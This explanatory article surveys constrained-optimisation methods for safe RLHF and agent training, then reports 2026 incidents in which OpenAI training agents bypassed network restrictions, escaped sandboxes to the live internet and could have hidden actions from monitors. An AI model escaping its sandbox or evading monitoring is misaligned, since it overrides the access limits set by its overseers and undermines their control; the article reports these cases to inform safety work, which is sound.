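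After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that judges would find the final model more helpful than the original in about 89% of comparisons and less harmful in about 80%. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

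These figures describe the finished model. During training, the method needs harmful responses, both as labelled examples and to adjust the multiplier. From the second round on, researchers wrote prompts to provoke them. Annotators had to read the responses, and the project held regular meetings to support the annotators' mental health.

### What later work changed

Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its constraint, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

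reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

If rewards range from 0 to R and λ is at least R/ε, the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than ε is larger than any possible reward. With a maximum reward of 10 and a permitted excess of 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. The experiments used a moderate λ instead, so the designer again has to guess the size of a penalty, although the penalty no longer affects a model that is within the limit.

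Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself, which takes a lot of memory. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) instead adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Safe RLHF also handles only single questions and answers. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the constrained problem to continuing interactions and proves that its algorithms converge.

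*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Agnihotri notes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly, as they do with robots.

The source of the harm signal has changed less. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures harm with a cost model that Dai and colleagues released. That model correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 70% of pairs. Gaps in the original labels can therefore affect experiments years later.

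### Staying within the limit throughout training

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests whether a language model can meet its constraint at every stage of training. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

helpfulness + η × ln(margin)

where the margin is the distance between the policy's average harmlessness and the required minimum. The second term pulls the policy away from the limit with a strength of η/margin. With η = 0.1, this is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.05. The algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the margin and keeps each update small enough to use up at most half of it.

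The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model with an initial helpfulness score of 2.39. The comparison method adjusts a multiplier, as Safe RLHF does.

| Method | Final helpfulness | Policies over the limit during training | Smallest estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable multiplier | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | 0% | +0.025 |

ZO-LBPG stayed within the limit but lost about a third of the improvement in helpfulness. Without any constraint, the margin fell to about −0.9.

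The result is hard to scale up. The researchers froze the model and trained only eight added parameters, while fine-tuning usually changes millions or more. At the batch sizes in the experiment, 300 updates require about 157 million human judgements, which the researchers simulated with the models from *Safe RLHF*. One term in the bound on the number of human judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies that term by 32.

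ZO-LBPG needs a safe starting policy. This is easier to find for a chatbot than for a robot, because an existing well-behaved model may work. But the method's safety margin is again an average. Its barrier restricts policy updates and doesn't check individual responses or tool calls before they take effect.

### From single answers to agents

Constrained optimisation carries over most directly when the cost can be counted. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains a system that coordinates language-model agents to spend as little as possible while reaching a reliability level set by the user. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), the model earns a reward only if the whole episode stays within its budget, which for a language model is a number of tokens. This makes a sparse reward even rarer, so the method starts with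 easier versions of the problem. If a model solves 30% of its problems but only one correct solution in 300 is short enough, the strict budget would reward 1 attempt in 1,000. A generous budget early on would reward most of the correct solutions.

Harm is harder to count than money or tokens, but the same optimisers can use an estimate of it. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Training takes place in a learned world model, so collisions are simulated. The optimiser compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that did better than average.

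Suppose two of four attempts succeed and earn 1, and one success and one failure also incur a safety cost of 10. If the algorithm subtracts the costs first and then standardises the results, it gets these scores:

| Attempt | Cost subtracted first | Standardised separately, multiplier 0.5 | Standardised separately, multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe success | −0.9 | 0.5 | −1 |
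| Safe failure | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Unsafe failure | −1.1 | −1.5 | −3 |

In the first column, success makes little difference. *SafeDojo* standardises reward and cost separately, so the multiplier controls the balance between them. The multiplier rises when violations exceed the limit. Like other constrained optimisers, the method still needs some successes to learn from.

The closest current counterpart to a safety critic may be the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that learned classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. These classifiers look for signs of concerning activity as it happens, whereas a safety critic predicts future failures. Using two stages makes sense because a classifier that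 raised just one false alarm per million tokens would raise 10,000 in a run of 10 billion.

### What does not transfer

A barrier certificate needs a compact description of the state, such as the car's distance and speed, and barrier methods are already hard to apply when the state has a few dozen dimensions. A language model's state is the whole conversation. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,176 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. An agent's state also includes the files and systems it can change.

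Text has perfectly predictable dynamics, because the next state is the old text plus the new token, but nobody can predict with the same certainty how a user will react or what a command will do on an unfamiliar computer. An engineer therefore can't calculate how early an agent must stop to avoid harm, as they could with a car's stopping distance. Some actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger, also can't be undone.

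Failures can also take a long time to discover. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since an incident in July 2026 and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A robot's fall can be labelled as a failure within seconds, but if an agent's violation is discovered weeks later, the recording may already be in the training data as a safe example.

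A learned cost model also becomes less reliable once a policy trains against it. Suppose 50 of 100 responses are harmful and the cost model detects 45 of them. If training removes those 45 and leaves the other responses in the same proportions, 5 of the remaining 55 are harmful, or 9%, but the cost model detects none. The true share could be higher if undetected responses earn more reward. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting new human labels on the latest model's responses in each round. This is harder with agents because a person may need to read hundreds of actions to judge one episode.

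### Can agents fail safely in a sandbox?

Developers can reply that violations during training matter much less for a software agent than for a robot. The agent can practise in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that developers can reset after each attempt. Deleting the wrong files there harms nobody, and thousands of copies of the agent can practise at once. Developers can then judge only the finished policy, as they would for a robot trained in a good simulator.

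This works only if the agent cannot get out of the sandbox. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run was working on a search task without permission to use the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that, after its permitted search tool returned unrelated results, the agent bypassed the network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

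OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones. OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model, although it said "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour".

Like any penalty, this one applied only after the violation. Preventing the first violation requires a control that stops an action before it takes effect. The constraint here is easier to specify than "harmless" because a computer can check every connection against a list of permitted ones. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

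Software may fail to enforce a rule even when it is written down. During an 11-day pause in training frontier models, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred.

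Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

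Failures in a sandbox are therefore cheaper than a robot's collisions, but securing the sandbox still takes money and time. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards for research environments has brought "great cost and delays" to its work on frontier models.
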